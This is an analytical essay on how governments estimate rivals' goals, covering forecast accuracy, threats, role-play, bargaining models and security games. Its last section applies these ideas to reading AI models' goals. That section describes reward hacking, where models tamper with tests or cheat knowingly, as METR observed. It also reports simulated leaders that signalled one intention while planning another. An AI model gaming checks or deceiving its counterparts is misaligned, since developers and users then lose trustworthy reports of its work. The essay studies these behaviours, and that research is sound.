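Another 54 assessments were too vague to test, because analysts wrote only that a country "might" or "could" seek the bomb. Wanting a bomb is also a fairly narrow goal. An analyst could be right that China wanted one but wrong about whether the aim was prestige, safety or threatening its neighbours. Some governments may have had no settled goal to discover. The historian Jeffrey Richelson, quoted in the appendix, remarked that not even the Indian government could have said whether India would one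 day build a bomb.

### How accurate are officials in general?

Studies of intelligence forecasts on other subjects use larger samples but reveal less about goals. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from memoranda that Canadian government analysts had written as part of their work. The forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination, with better discrimination among senior analysts than junior ones. When the analysts erred, they tended to be too cautious.

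Some of these forecasts involved a rival's intentions. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, printed an edited example in which an analyst gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. If no war follows, the reason may be that neither country wanted one, that neither could win one, or that wars are rare. If war does follow, the analyst was not necessarily mistaken, since events with a probability of one in ten sometimes happen. The public dataset for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* records details such as each forecast's difficulty and importance, but its description doesn't mention anything that would separate forecasts about goals from the rest.

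Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but worried that the Canadian analysts were not comparable with the less accurate experts in earlier research. Analysts who answer easier questions will look more skilful. The Canadians were also writing about their own specialities and could presumably leave out questions they had no idea how to answer.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gave officials no such choice and got a much worse result. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four defence colleges and training programmes. Each person judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, making 63,130 judgements in total. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely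 certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored the numerical answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28. The statements officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence more than cancelled out this advantage.

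Misjudged goals can have caused hardly any of this error, because most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Officials were, if anything, more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future. But those included whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, which depends on far more than what one side wants. The survey also measured quick intuitions, whereas a written intelligence estimate takes much longer and colleagues can correct it.

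One of Friedman's experiments bears on how officials might judge a rival. He asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110. Officials tended to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they were shown was true. If the same holds for goals, a government that asks its analysts "Does R want the province?" will get a more alarming answer than one that asks "Is R content with the border?"

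### Threats that fail and wars that go wrong

Other researchers have counted the outcomes when governments act on their beliefs about rivals. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) presents a dataset of compellent threats, which are military threats meant to make another state change what it is doing. The dataset was needed because most research had concentrated on threats meant to deter. Across more than 200 compellent threats, states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

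A threat can fail even when the government behind it has made no mistake, so a failure rate of 70 per cent doesn't prove that governments misjudge what their rivals will fight for. In the earlier bargaining example, state A was right about the odds, yet its best demand was one B would refuse half the time. If A's cost of war were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same demand would be worthwhile even if B accepted it just 22 per cent of the time.

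Threats also fail because the target thinks, sometimes correctly, that they are a bluff. A target may refuse because it cannot comply, or because it does not believe that complying will bring peace, which may have been true of Tehran in 2026. The threats that researchers can count are a biased sample, because states that would give in easily may do so before anyone threatens them, which leaves the stubborn ones in the data. Similarly, Downes and Glaser argue that if a state has already taken a rival's nuclear arsenal into account when it enters a crisis, a reminder of the arsenal is unlikely to change its mind.

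In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut examined 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55 per cent of the time. In the 23 wars since 1945, it won 33 per cent of the time. They assume that states start wars intending to win, so they count each defeat of the starting side as a miscalculation. By that measure, miscalculation has become much more common. But the trend depends on which wars are counted. Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray looked only at wars involving great powers and found that attackers won more often in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than in the previous three.

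The assumption is also too strong. Lindley and Schildkraut acknowledge that Sadat probably did not expect a military victory in 1973, but reply that he would have preferred one. Almost anyone who starts a war would prefer to win it, and that does not make defeat a sign of error. The R that values the province at 200 does well to attack even when its chance of success is one in three. If many such states attacked at those odds, they would lose about two thirds of their wars without misjudging anything. Jervis adds that states often go to war because they fear what will happen if they don't, so it is not surprising that those who start wars often lose them.

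An attacker that miscalculated may have misjudged its own army, the enemy's army, the weather or an ally. Some attackers misjudged the enemy's goals, as Hitler did in 1940 when he believed Britain would make peace, but the win rate does not distinguish these errors from the others.

Studies of misperception itself can make that separation, though they do not produce rates. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) distinguished misjudged capabilities from misjudged intentions and traced how each might lead to war. Military overconfidence comes mainly from misjudging capabilities, while failed appeasement and spirals in which two states arm against each other come more often from misjudging intentions. Levy also stressed how hard it is to establish that a misperception occurred and that it made a difference.

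*Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (Duelfer and Dyson, 2011) compares what the United States and Iraq believed about each other with what insiders said was true. The evidence was unusually good because Charles Duelfer had inspected Iraq's weapons programmes for the United Nations, questioned its former leaders after the war and dealt regularly with officials in Washington. Misjudged goals were an important part of what went wrong, but Duelfer and Dyson studied only this one relationship, which they chose because it went so badly.

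### Are some failures inevitable?

If the error rate is unknown, it is also unclear how far anyone could reduce it. Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation of intelligence can prevent serious failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms fade as memories of the last disaster do. He blamed the worst failures mainly on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or planning for the worst case, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. For example, an official commission in 2005 recommended more centres where agencies would pool their analysis. According to a CIA review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts warned that these would reduce competition between analysts and create large new bureaucracies.

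The evidence on forecasting is more encouraging. Before the survey, some of Friedman's officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They were more accurate than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.274 against 0.291. Friedman also cites research in which intelligence analysts became more accurate after watching six training videos. Miller's analysts improved much more, from 39 per cent correct in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960. He credits them with learning from their early failures. New staff do not seem to explain the jump between 1958 and 1960, since the board in charge of the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958. Spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the forecasts improved.

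These results are compatible with Betts's argument, because he claims that some failures will always occur, not that their number is fixed. Sherman Kent's board, for example, was responsible for the nuclear estimates that Miller found so accurate in the early 1960s, but in September 1962 it also estimated that missiles in Cuba were unlikely.

Training may also help governments less than Friedman's experiment suggests. About 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution, and the trained officials still did worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent. Caution helps people who are wildly overconfident about facts, but it does not help them tell the 2 dangerous crises from the 98 harmless ones. A government that cautiously prepared for an attack in all 100 would spend 500, more than the 200 it would lose by never preparing. To do better, it needs analysts who can tell which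 crises are dangerous, but attacks are rare, so analysts get few chances to learn.

Leaders' failure to act on warnings, which Betts pointed out, further limits the benefits of training. Suppose training raised the share of attacks that analysts foresee from 60 to 90 per cent, but leaders acted on only half the warnings. The government would then be ready for 45 per cent of attacks instead of 30, which is a worthwhile gain but still less than half.

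### How someone could measure the rate

To measure how often governments misjudge rivals' goals, a researcher would first need a full list of crises, chosen by a rule that ignores how they ended. The list could include every dispute in which one state moved troops or backed a demand with a threat. Such lists are feasible, since *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every threat and mobilisation that American presidents have used to compel other states since 1970. The researcher should also include assessments of rivals' goals made on fixed dates in quiet periods, because a government that wrongly fears a peaceful rival may never have a crisis with it.

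For each case, the study needs a dated prediction of the rival's goals, separate from any prediction about its beliefs, its army or its actions. An analyst might give a 60 per cent chance that R mainly wants the harbour, 30 per cent that it wants to protect the minority and 10 per cent that it wants to distract its public. Making the numbers add up to 100 would counter the tendency to believe whichever goal the question mentions. The analyst should also predict something that follows from each goal, such as whether R would accept guarantees for the minority and leave the harbour alone. The researcher would have to record how the government responded to the prediction, so that a warning that prevented an attack did not count as an error.

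Yarhi-Milo has already classified officials' past views of Soviet and German aims, and historians could begin by judging which officials were right. For current rivals, intelligence services would have to start recording how often their assessments prove correct. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most do not, and so do not know how accurate they are.

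The last requirement is the rival's own records. People who have not seen the predictions should read the minutes, orders and budgets and decide what the rival wanted, with "impossible to tell" as a permitted answer. Jervis warns that this may often be the honest answer, even with full access to the records. If the readers can settle 120 of 200 cases, and the government was wrong in 30 of those, its error rate is 25 per cent for the settled cases but could be anywhere from 15 to 55 per cent for all 200, depending on the other 80.

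The available records will not be a random sample either. Governments seldom open their secret files to a rival, and the best evidence tends to come from regimes that have lost a war or collapsed. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* describes captured files that became available only because the United States had overthrown the government that wrote them. A study of such files would measure how well governments read rivals that later fell, and its results might not apply well to rivals still in power.

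## Which methods predict adversaries better than unaided judgement?

Researchers can compare prediction methods without knowing how often governments misread their rivals. They apply several methods to the same disputes and count how often each correctly predicts the outcome. Few have done this with real conflicts, and the fullest comparisons come from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong.

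### Acting out the conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried to predict its rivals' behaviour. The government was about to split a state-owned generator into three competitors, so Contact's executives played the new companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The behaviour in the simulations differed so much from what the executives expected that they ignored the result. A Contact manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

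In simulated interaction, as Green and Armstrong call it, each participant takes the role of one party to a dispute, and the group acts out the dispute until it reaches a decision, which serves as the forecast. Green compared this method with unaided judgement and with the forecasts of game theorists, using disguised descriptions of six real conflicts. Some students used unaided judgement to pick the most likely decision from a short list, and the game theorists picked from the same list using their expertise. Simulated interaction was right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and unaided judgement 28 per cent.

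The game theorists' lead over the students came from a single case that did not involve interaction between opposing parties. When Armstrong (2002) excluded that case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists did no better than chance. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts.

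| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
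| Steel managers argue over investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The results contradicted most people's expectations. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for students acting out the roles.

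Repeating the simulation helped further. The most common simulation result was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

In Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011), participants only imagined the roles in nine conflicts. The 27 naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time and the 103 less experienced students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for chance and 60 per cent for simulated interaction on the same conflicts. A likely reason for the gap is that someone thinking alone has to work out a whole chain of offers and replies, while a role player only has to respond to what the other side has just said.

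Experts did better when they compared the dispute with similar ones in the past. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts listed such cases and an administrator derived a forecast from them, which raised accuracy from 32 to 46 per cent. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts' confidence in their unaided judgement was a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were correct in 28 per cent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones.

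### How good is the evidence for role-playing?

Simulated interaction predicted all eight conflicts more accurately than the game theorists did. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. But the eight conflicts may not resemble those that worry governments. Only one was between states, and Green ran just ten simulations of it.

The studies also test game theorists better than they test game theory. The experts spent less than 40 minutes on most of their forecasts, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. Those who took longer were no more accurate, but a proper model of a takeover battle might take weeks to build. The economist Gary Bolton argued in *Game Theory's Role in Role-Playing* (2002) that designing a role-play itself requires some game theory, for example to decide which parties matter and what each can do.

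Hindsight may also be a problem, because Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended. However, the game theorists and unaided students worked from the same descriptions as the role players, so hindsight in the descriptions cannot easily explain why the role players were right twice as often.

A more serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from two allied researchers. Armstrong had recommended role-playing before Green's first study, and he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with reviewers' concerns. Armstrong's favourable assessment is weaker evidence than a replication by a sceptic. Role-playing's advantage is so large that some bias would probably not account for all of it, but its size is uncertain.

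The method also needs a description of what the parties want. Green interviewed the people involved in the pay-grade dispute and had them comment on his drafts, but State R's neighbour cannot do that. If its description of R mentions only a harbour and leaves out the nation's birthplace, the role players will act out a dispute over the harbour alone. They will also fill any gaps with their own preferences, which is mirror-imaging.

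### The CIA's bargaining model

In the early 1980s the CIA began using a model, created by Bueno de Mesquita, that leaves the interaction to a computer. Analysts knew the commercial version as Policon, and the agency later had its own version called Factions. The model treats a foreign government as a set of competing groups, and experts on the country supply three numbers for each group:

- its position on the issue, on a scale such as 0 to 100;
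- its influence, meaning the power it could bring to bear;
- its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others.

Suppose 0 means that State R drops its claim to the province and 100 means that it invades.

| Group | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 10 | 70 | 0.4 | 28 |
| President | 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
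| Army | 100 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

A simple forecast is the position that would win a majority vote if each group had the number of votes in the last column. Here that is the president's position, 60, because neither the army nor the finance ministry has a majority without him. If an election distracts the president and his salience drops to 0.2, he has only 20 votes. The army's 54 votes then outweigh the other groups' combined 48, and the forecast jumps to 100, which makes R much more dangerous even though no group has changed what it wants.

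The full model then simulates bargaining. For each pair of groups, it estimates whether either would expect to gain by challenging the other, given which side the remaining groups would probably support. A group that expects to lose moves towards its challenger. The model recalculates each group's position and repeats the process until further rounds would change little.

Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, reported that a model of this kind was accurate in 90 per cent of more than 1,200 tests while he was at the agency. Bueno de Mesquita, who has an obvious stake in the result, cites this as evidence for such models. Outsiders cannot check the scoring, because the full set of forecasts is not public.

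Feder's earlier article, *Factions and Policon* (1987), gives the more useful comparison. Ordinary intelligence analysis predicted the general outcome about as often as Policon did, but Policon got the specifics right twice as often. Analysts might predict, for example, that a government would adopt some austerity measures, while the model predicted how severe they would be. The model's main advantage was therefore precision, and the 90 per cent figure alone does not show that it outperformed the analysts.

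Academics later tested Bueno de Mesquita's model on European Union decisions, where outsiders could compare it with rival models. *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, covered 162 disputed issues. The book's comparison of the models, Achen's *Evaluating political decision-making models* (2009), found that an average of the actors' positions, weighted by influence and salience, predicted outcomes at least as well as the more elaborate bargaining models. Bueno de Mesquita's model did worse than this weighted average. Because the average uses the same expert estimates without modelling any bargaining, most of the predictive accuracy probably came from the estimates.

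In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004), Bueno de Mesquita welcomed such comparisons as "exceptionally rare" in political science, but questioned whether the researchers had measured the variables in ways that suited every model equally well. He has since developed a new model. The EU is also an odd place to test a theory of threats, since its members usually try to avoid outvoting or coercing one another. His model might do better among enemies, but experts would find it harder to supply the positions. They can interview the negotiators in Brussels, whereas an expert on R might know only the positions that the army and the president take in public.

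### Adversarial risk analysis, step by step

Policon needs one figure for each group's position. Adversarial risk analysis, which Banks and colleagues survey, instead lets the analyst enter a range of possible values and beliefs for the rival. Suppose State R's neighbour is again choosing between missiles and a tour of its fortifications. The missiles would raise R's loss in a defeat from 60 to 100, while the tour would convince R that R's chance of success is 0.3.

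1. The neighbour writes down its uncertainty about R. It thinks V, the value of the province to R, could be anything from 0 to 200, and p, R's own estimate of its chance of success, anything from 0.2 to 0.8. It treats all values in these ranges as equally likely.
2. A computer draws one V and one p at random and works out what an R with those numbers would do under each policy.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often R attacks.
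4. The neighbour picks the policy with the lowest expected harm.

The table shows four possible draws, with the expected utility of attacking for each.

| V | p | No new policy | Missiles | Tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.5 | +45: attacks | +25: attacks | +3: attacks |
| 90 | 0.6 | +30: attacks | +14: attacks | −15: stays at home |
| 120 | 0.4 | +12: attacks | −12: stays at home | −6: stays at home |
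| 170 | 0.25 | −2.5: stays at home | −32.5: stays at home | +9: attacks |

In the last draw the tour backfires, because R had thought its chances were even worse than 0.3. Over many draws, R attacks about 61 per cent of the time if the neighbour does nothing, 44 per cent if it buys missiles and 30 per cent if it gives the tour. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, buying the missiles would do 10, and giving the tour would do 15 because it reveals military secrets. The expected harm is then 61 for doing nothing, 54 for the missiles and 45 for the tour, so the neighbour gives the tour.

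The neighbour never had to decide what R wants, but its answer still depends on the range it chose. If it thinks V lies between 100 and 300 instead, the chance of an attack becomes 92 per cent if it does nothing, 76 per cent with the missiles and 80 per cent with the tour. The expected harm is then 92 for doing nothing, 86 for the missiles and 95 for the tour, so the tour goes from the best policy to the worst.

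The neighbour can also allow for a faulty choice rule. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a frontier commander will attack regardless of the numbers, its estimate of the chance of an attack after the tour in the original example rises from 30 to 37 per cent.

The analysis gets harder if R has to act without knowing which policy the neighbour has chosen. The neighbour must then estimate what R expects it to do, which may depend on what R thinks the neighbour expects of R. Banks and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people rarely go beyond two steps of this reasoning except in highly structured games such as chess. They also warn that every version of the method takes significant effort.

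There is little evidence on the method's accuracy. The most direct test was the small laboratory study of forecasts about Theresa May and other public figures, in which formulas that allow for some unpredictability did better. In adversarial risk analysis, much of that unpredictability comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the rival's goals and beliefs.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Experiments with security games provide better evidence on how much a forecast should allow for an adversary's mistakes. A defence that is ideal against a perfectly rational attacker can be dangerous against a human one. Suppose a defender has one guard to protect two targets, a palace and a warehouse. Attacking the palace when it is unguarded would gain the attacker 10 units and do the defender 100 units of harm. Attacking the warehouse when it is unguarded would gain him 6 and do her 5. An attack on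 a guarded target achieves nothing.

If she guards the palace 63 per cent of the time, the palace is worth 3.7 to him and the warehouse 3.78. A perfectly rational attacker chooses the warehouse, so her expected loss is about 3. But a human attacker may hardly notice a difference of 0.08. If he picks either target with equal probability, her expected loss rises to about 20. She would do better to guard the palace all the time, because then she would never lose more than 5.

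Thanh Nguyen and colleagues tested such defences in 11,102 games played by 547 people in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013). One defence used the weighted-sum model of how people choose targets, with the logit rule to allow for their mistakes. It significantly outperformed a rival defence that guarded against mistakes without modelling them. The researchers also recruited security and intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers in the other experiments. Even against these experts, defences based on the model of human choice did better than those that assumed perfect rationality.

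The players and researchers in these games knew what each target was worth, but researchers do not know real poachers' payoffs. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Debarun Kar and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A system built from decision trees, which sort places by features associated with past poaching, predicted attacks better than models of how poachers weigh risk and reward. During a one-month field test, rangers using the system found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set.

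With enough data on past attacks, an observer can predict a rival without modelling its goals, but the patterns may stop holding when circumstances change. If the price of ivory doubled, a ranger who knew that poachers wanted money could predict that they would take more risks, but the decision trees' data might not include a similar change.

### Language models as foreign leaders

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can play both sides of a crisis thousands of times for much less than it costs to assemble a room of officials. Simulated interaction could use models instead of people if the models behaved like the people they stood in for.

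*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early test by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices were similar overall, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on individual actions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious limitation for predicting a particular leader, because the forecast depends on how that leader differs from others.

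Later studies found that models also have tendencies of their own. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An analyst who used one of them to play a Russian leader could therefore get a different forecast from another company's model.

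Models also imitate people poorly in much simpler games. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2025), Yuan Gao and colleagues used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus of 20 if it is exactly one unit less than the other player's request. The best request depends on how many steps ahead the other player is thinking. Nearly all the approaches the researchers tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices, for varied and unpredictable reasons that included the language of the instructions.

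Training a model on human choices can help predict what people will do. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an existing language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. Nobody has a comparable record of choices by heads of government in nuclear crises, so it is unclear how much this approach could improve forecasts of what those leaders would do.

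In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs and sometimes signalled one intention while planning something else. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

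Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and in 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. The comparison with Payne's simulations is rough, because his scenarios may have been more extreme than most real crises and he did not run the same games with people. But a model that never backs down would be poor at predicting a rival who might. Payne thinks such simulations could be a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Companies have released more capable models since these tests, but a model that is better at strategy may not be better at imitating a particular person.

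### What each method assumes about goals

All these methods except the decision trees need some information or assumption about what the rival wants. They differ in how much they need and in what happens when it is wrong.

| Method | What the analyst supplies about goals | If the real goal is different |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated interaction | A description of what each party wants | The players act out the wrong dispute |
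| Expected-utility bargaining model | Each group's position on the issue | The model gives a precise forecast of the wrong bargain |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A range of possible goals, with probabilities | The forecast can still be useful if the range includes the real goal |
| Models of error-prone attackers | The value of each target to the attacker, or many past attacks to fit | Allowing for mistakes covers small errors about values, but not large ones |
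| Decision trees fitted to past attacks | Nothing | Predictions hold until circumstances change |
| Language models | A description of the leader, which the model may not follow | The model's own tendencies may matter more than the description |

Adversarial risk analysis is the most suitable of these methods when a rival rarely acts and its goal is unknown, but it is also one of the least tested. Simulated interaction has better evidence behind it but needs a goal to start from. An analyst could combine the two by writing a separate description of the rival for each plausible goal and running the simulation several times with each description.

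Suppose State R's neighbour again thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that R wants the harbour, a 30 per cent chance that it wants to protect the minority and a 10 per cent chance that it wants to distract the public. If the neighbour runs ten simulations for each goal, and R's role players attack in eight, two and five of them, the overall chance of an attack is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 59 per cent. Before making the real R an offer, such as international guarantees for the minority, the neighbour could also use the simulations to check how well R's response would show which goal it has.

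## How well can observers read the goals of today's AI systems?

An AI developer has advantages that State R's neighbour lacks. It can put the real system, not a role player, in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions and compare the results. With many recent systems, it can also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. But the developer cannot rely on a shared human psychology to rule out strange explanations of the system's behaviour.

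### How a model gets its goals

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and billions of adjustable numbers determine what it writes. Developers first adjust these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then train it to be a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that can also take actions, such as running programs, is called an agent.

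The score is the training signal. It may not match what the developer intended, and the goal the finished system acts on may differ from both. Suppose a developer wants working software and gives each attempt a score of 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. As long as the tests are sound, a model whose goal is to write working software can get the same scores as one whose goal is only to pass tests. But if a test is impossible to pass honestly, the first model would report the problem, while the second might tamper with the test.

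Faulty tests can also push a model towards the wrong goal. If 20 of 1,000 training tasks can only be passed by cheating, a model that never cheats scores at most 980, while one that cheats can score 1,000. Training then rewards cheating, although the developer never wanted it.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, found such behaviour in its own evaluations. By monitoring chains of thought, its researchers caught models cheating on tasks while aware that users did not want them to. The models had therefore not simply misunderstood the users' wishes, but it remains unclear which goal they were pursuing, since many goals fit the same behaviour.

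### Can a utility function describe a language model?

A model's answers might be too inconsistent for any utility function to describe. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options.

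The answers varied, so the researchers fitted utilities that vary too. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If x has an average utility 0.8 higher than y, and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 79 per cent of the time.

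Larger models fitted this description better. The researchers looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. The researchers could estimate the utilities from activity inside the larger models almost as accurately as from their answers, which suggests that the ranking is not just a pattern fitted to the answers afterwards.

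But a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. A program that ranked outcomes by how cheerfully they were worded would never produce a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking affects what models say in other settings, though a model that names a painting has not had to give anything up to save it.

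The most widely noticed results concerned trade-offs between lives. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Such a ratio can make a mild tendency look extreme. The researchers assumed that the utility of N lives rises with the logarithm of N, as a × ln(N) + b. If a is 0.2 for both countries and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life, the exchange rate is ten to one, because 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46. But if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would choose the Japanese life over the American one only about 68 per cent of the time.

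The researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between 1,000 dollars now and another sum after a delay of up to five years. Its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and did not fit a constant rate. People tend to discount in a similar way. An observer who assumed a constant rate would therefore misjudge GPT-4o's patience, and Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of error can badly distort the goals inferred from behaviour.

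### When a new wording gives a new answer

Other researchers have found that models' apparent values depend heavily on how one asks. Earlier studies using a popular political questionnaire had often forced models to pick one of its multiple-choice answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when nobody forced them to choose. The answers also depended on how researchers forced a choice, and paraphrasing a question could change them.

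Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion about cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Changes in format that should have made no difference often altered the preferences models expressed. They argued that a narrow set of experiments can misrepresent a model's values, for example when researchers leave out a neutral option. A model that must choose between an American and a Japanese life cannot answer that they are worth the same.

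Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of these problems. They translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions within pages of software text. The utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across the versions. But every version required a choice between two options, so these checks do not address the objection to forced choices.

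Mazeika and colleagues closely studied one effect of forcing a choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With 10,000 dollars on offer it took the money in either order, and with 1,000 dollars it took the car in either order. They think a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference, and they count such answers as a 50–50 preference. Counting them this way made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models. Their interpretation is plausible because GPT-4o's answers changed in a sensible direction when the sum changed.

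The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the size of each preference. A model that ranks an asteroid impact far below a free kayak will probably do so in any language. Across 500 outcomes, large differences like this can produce a high correlation even if many close comparisons flip. An observer can therefore put some trust in a model's strong preferences, but much less in its ranking of two outcomes it values almost equally.

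A model can also have several consistent sets of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as particular American politicians, then fitted utilities to each one. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The utilities fitted to an ordinary chatbot may likewise describe the assistant that training has taught it to play. They would still help predict its behaviour in that role, but perhaps not after an unusual instruction moved it into a different one.

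### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

When a model does something its developer did not want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no stable goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

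The table applies one of their three measures to a four-option question whose correct answer is B. The chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from the correct answer.

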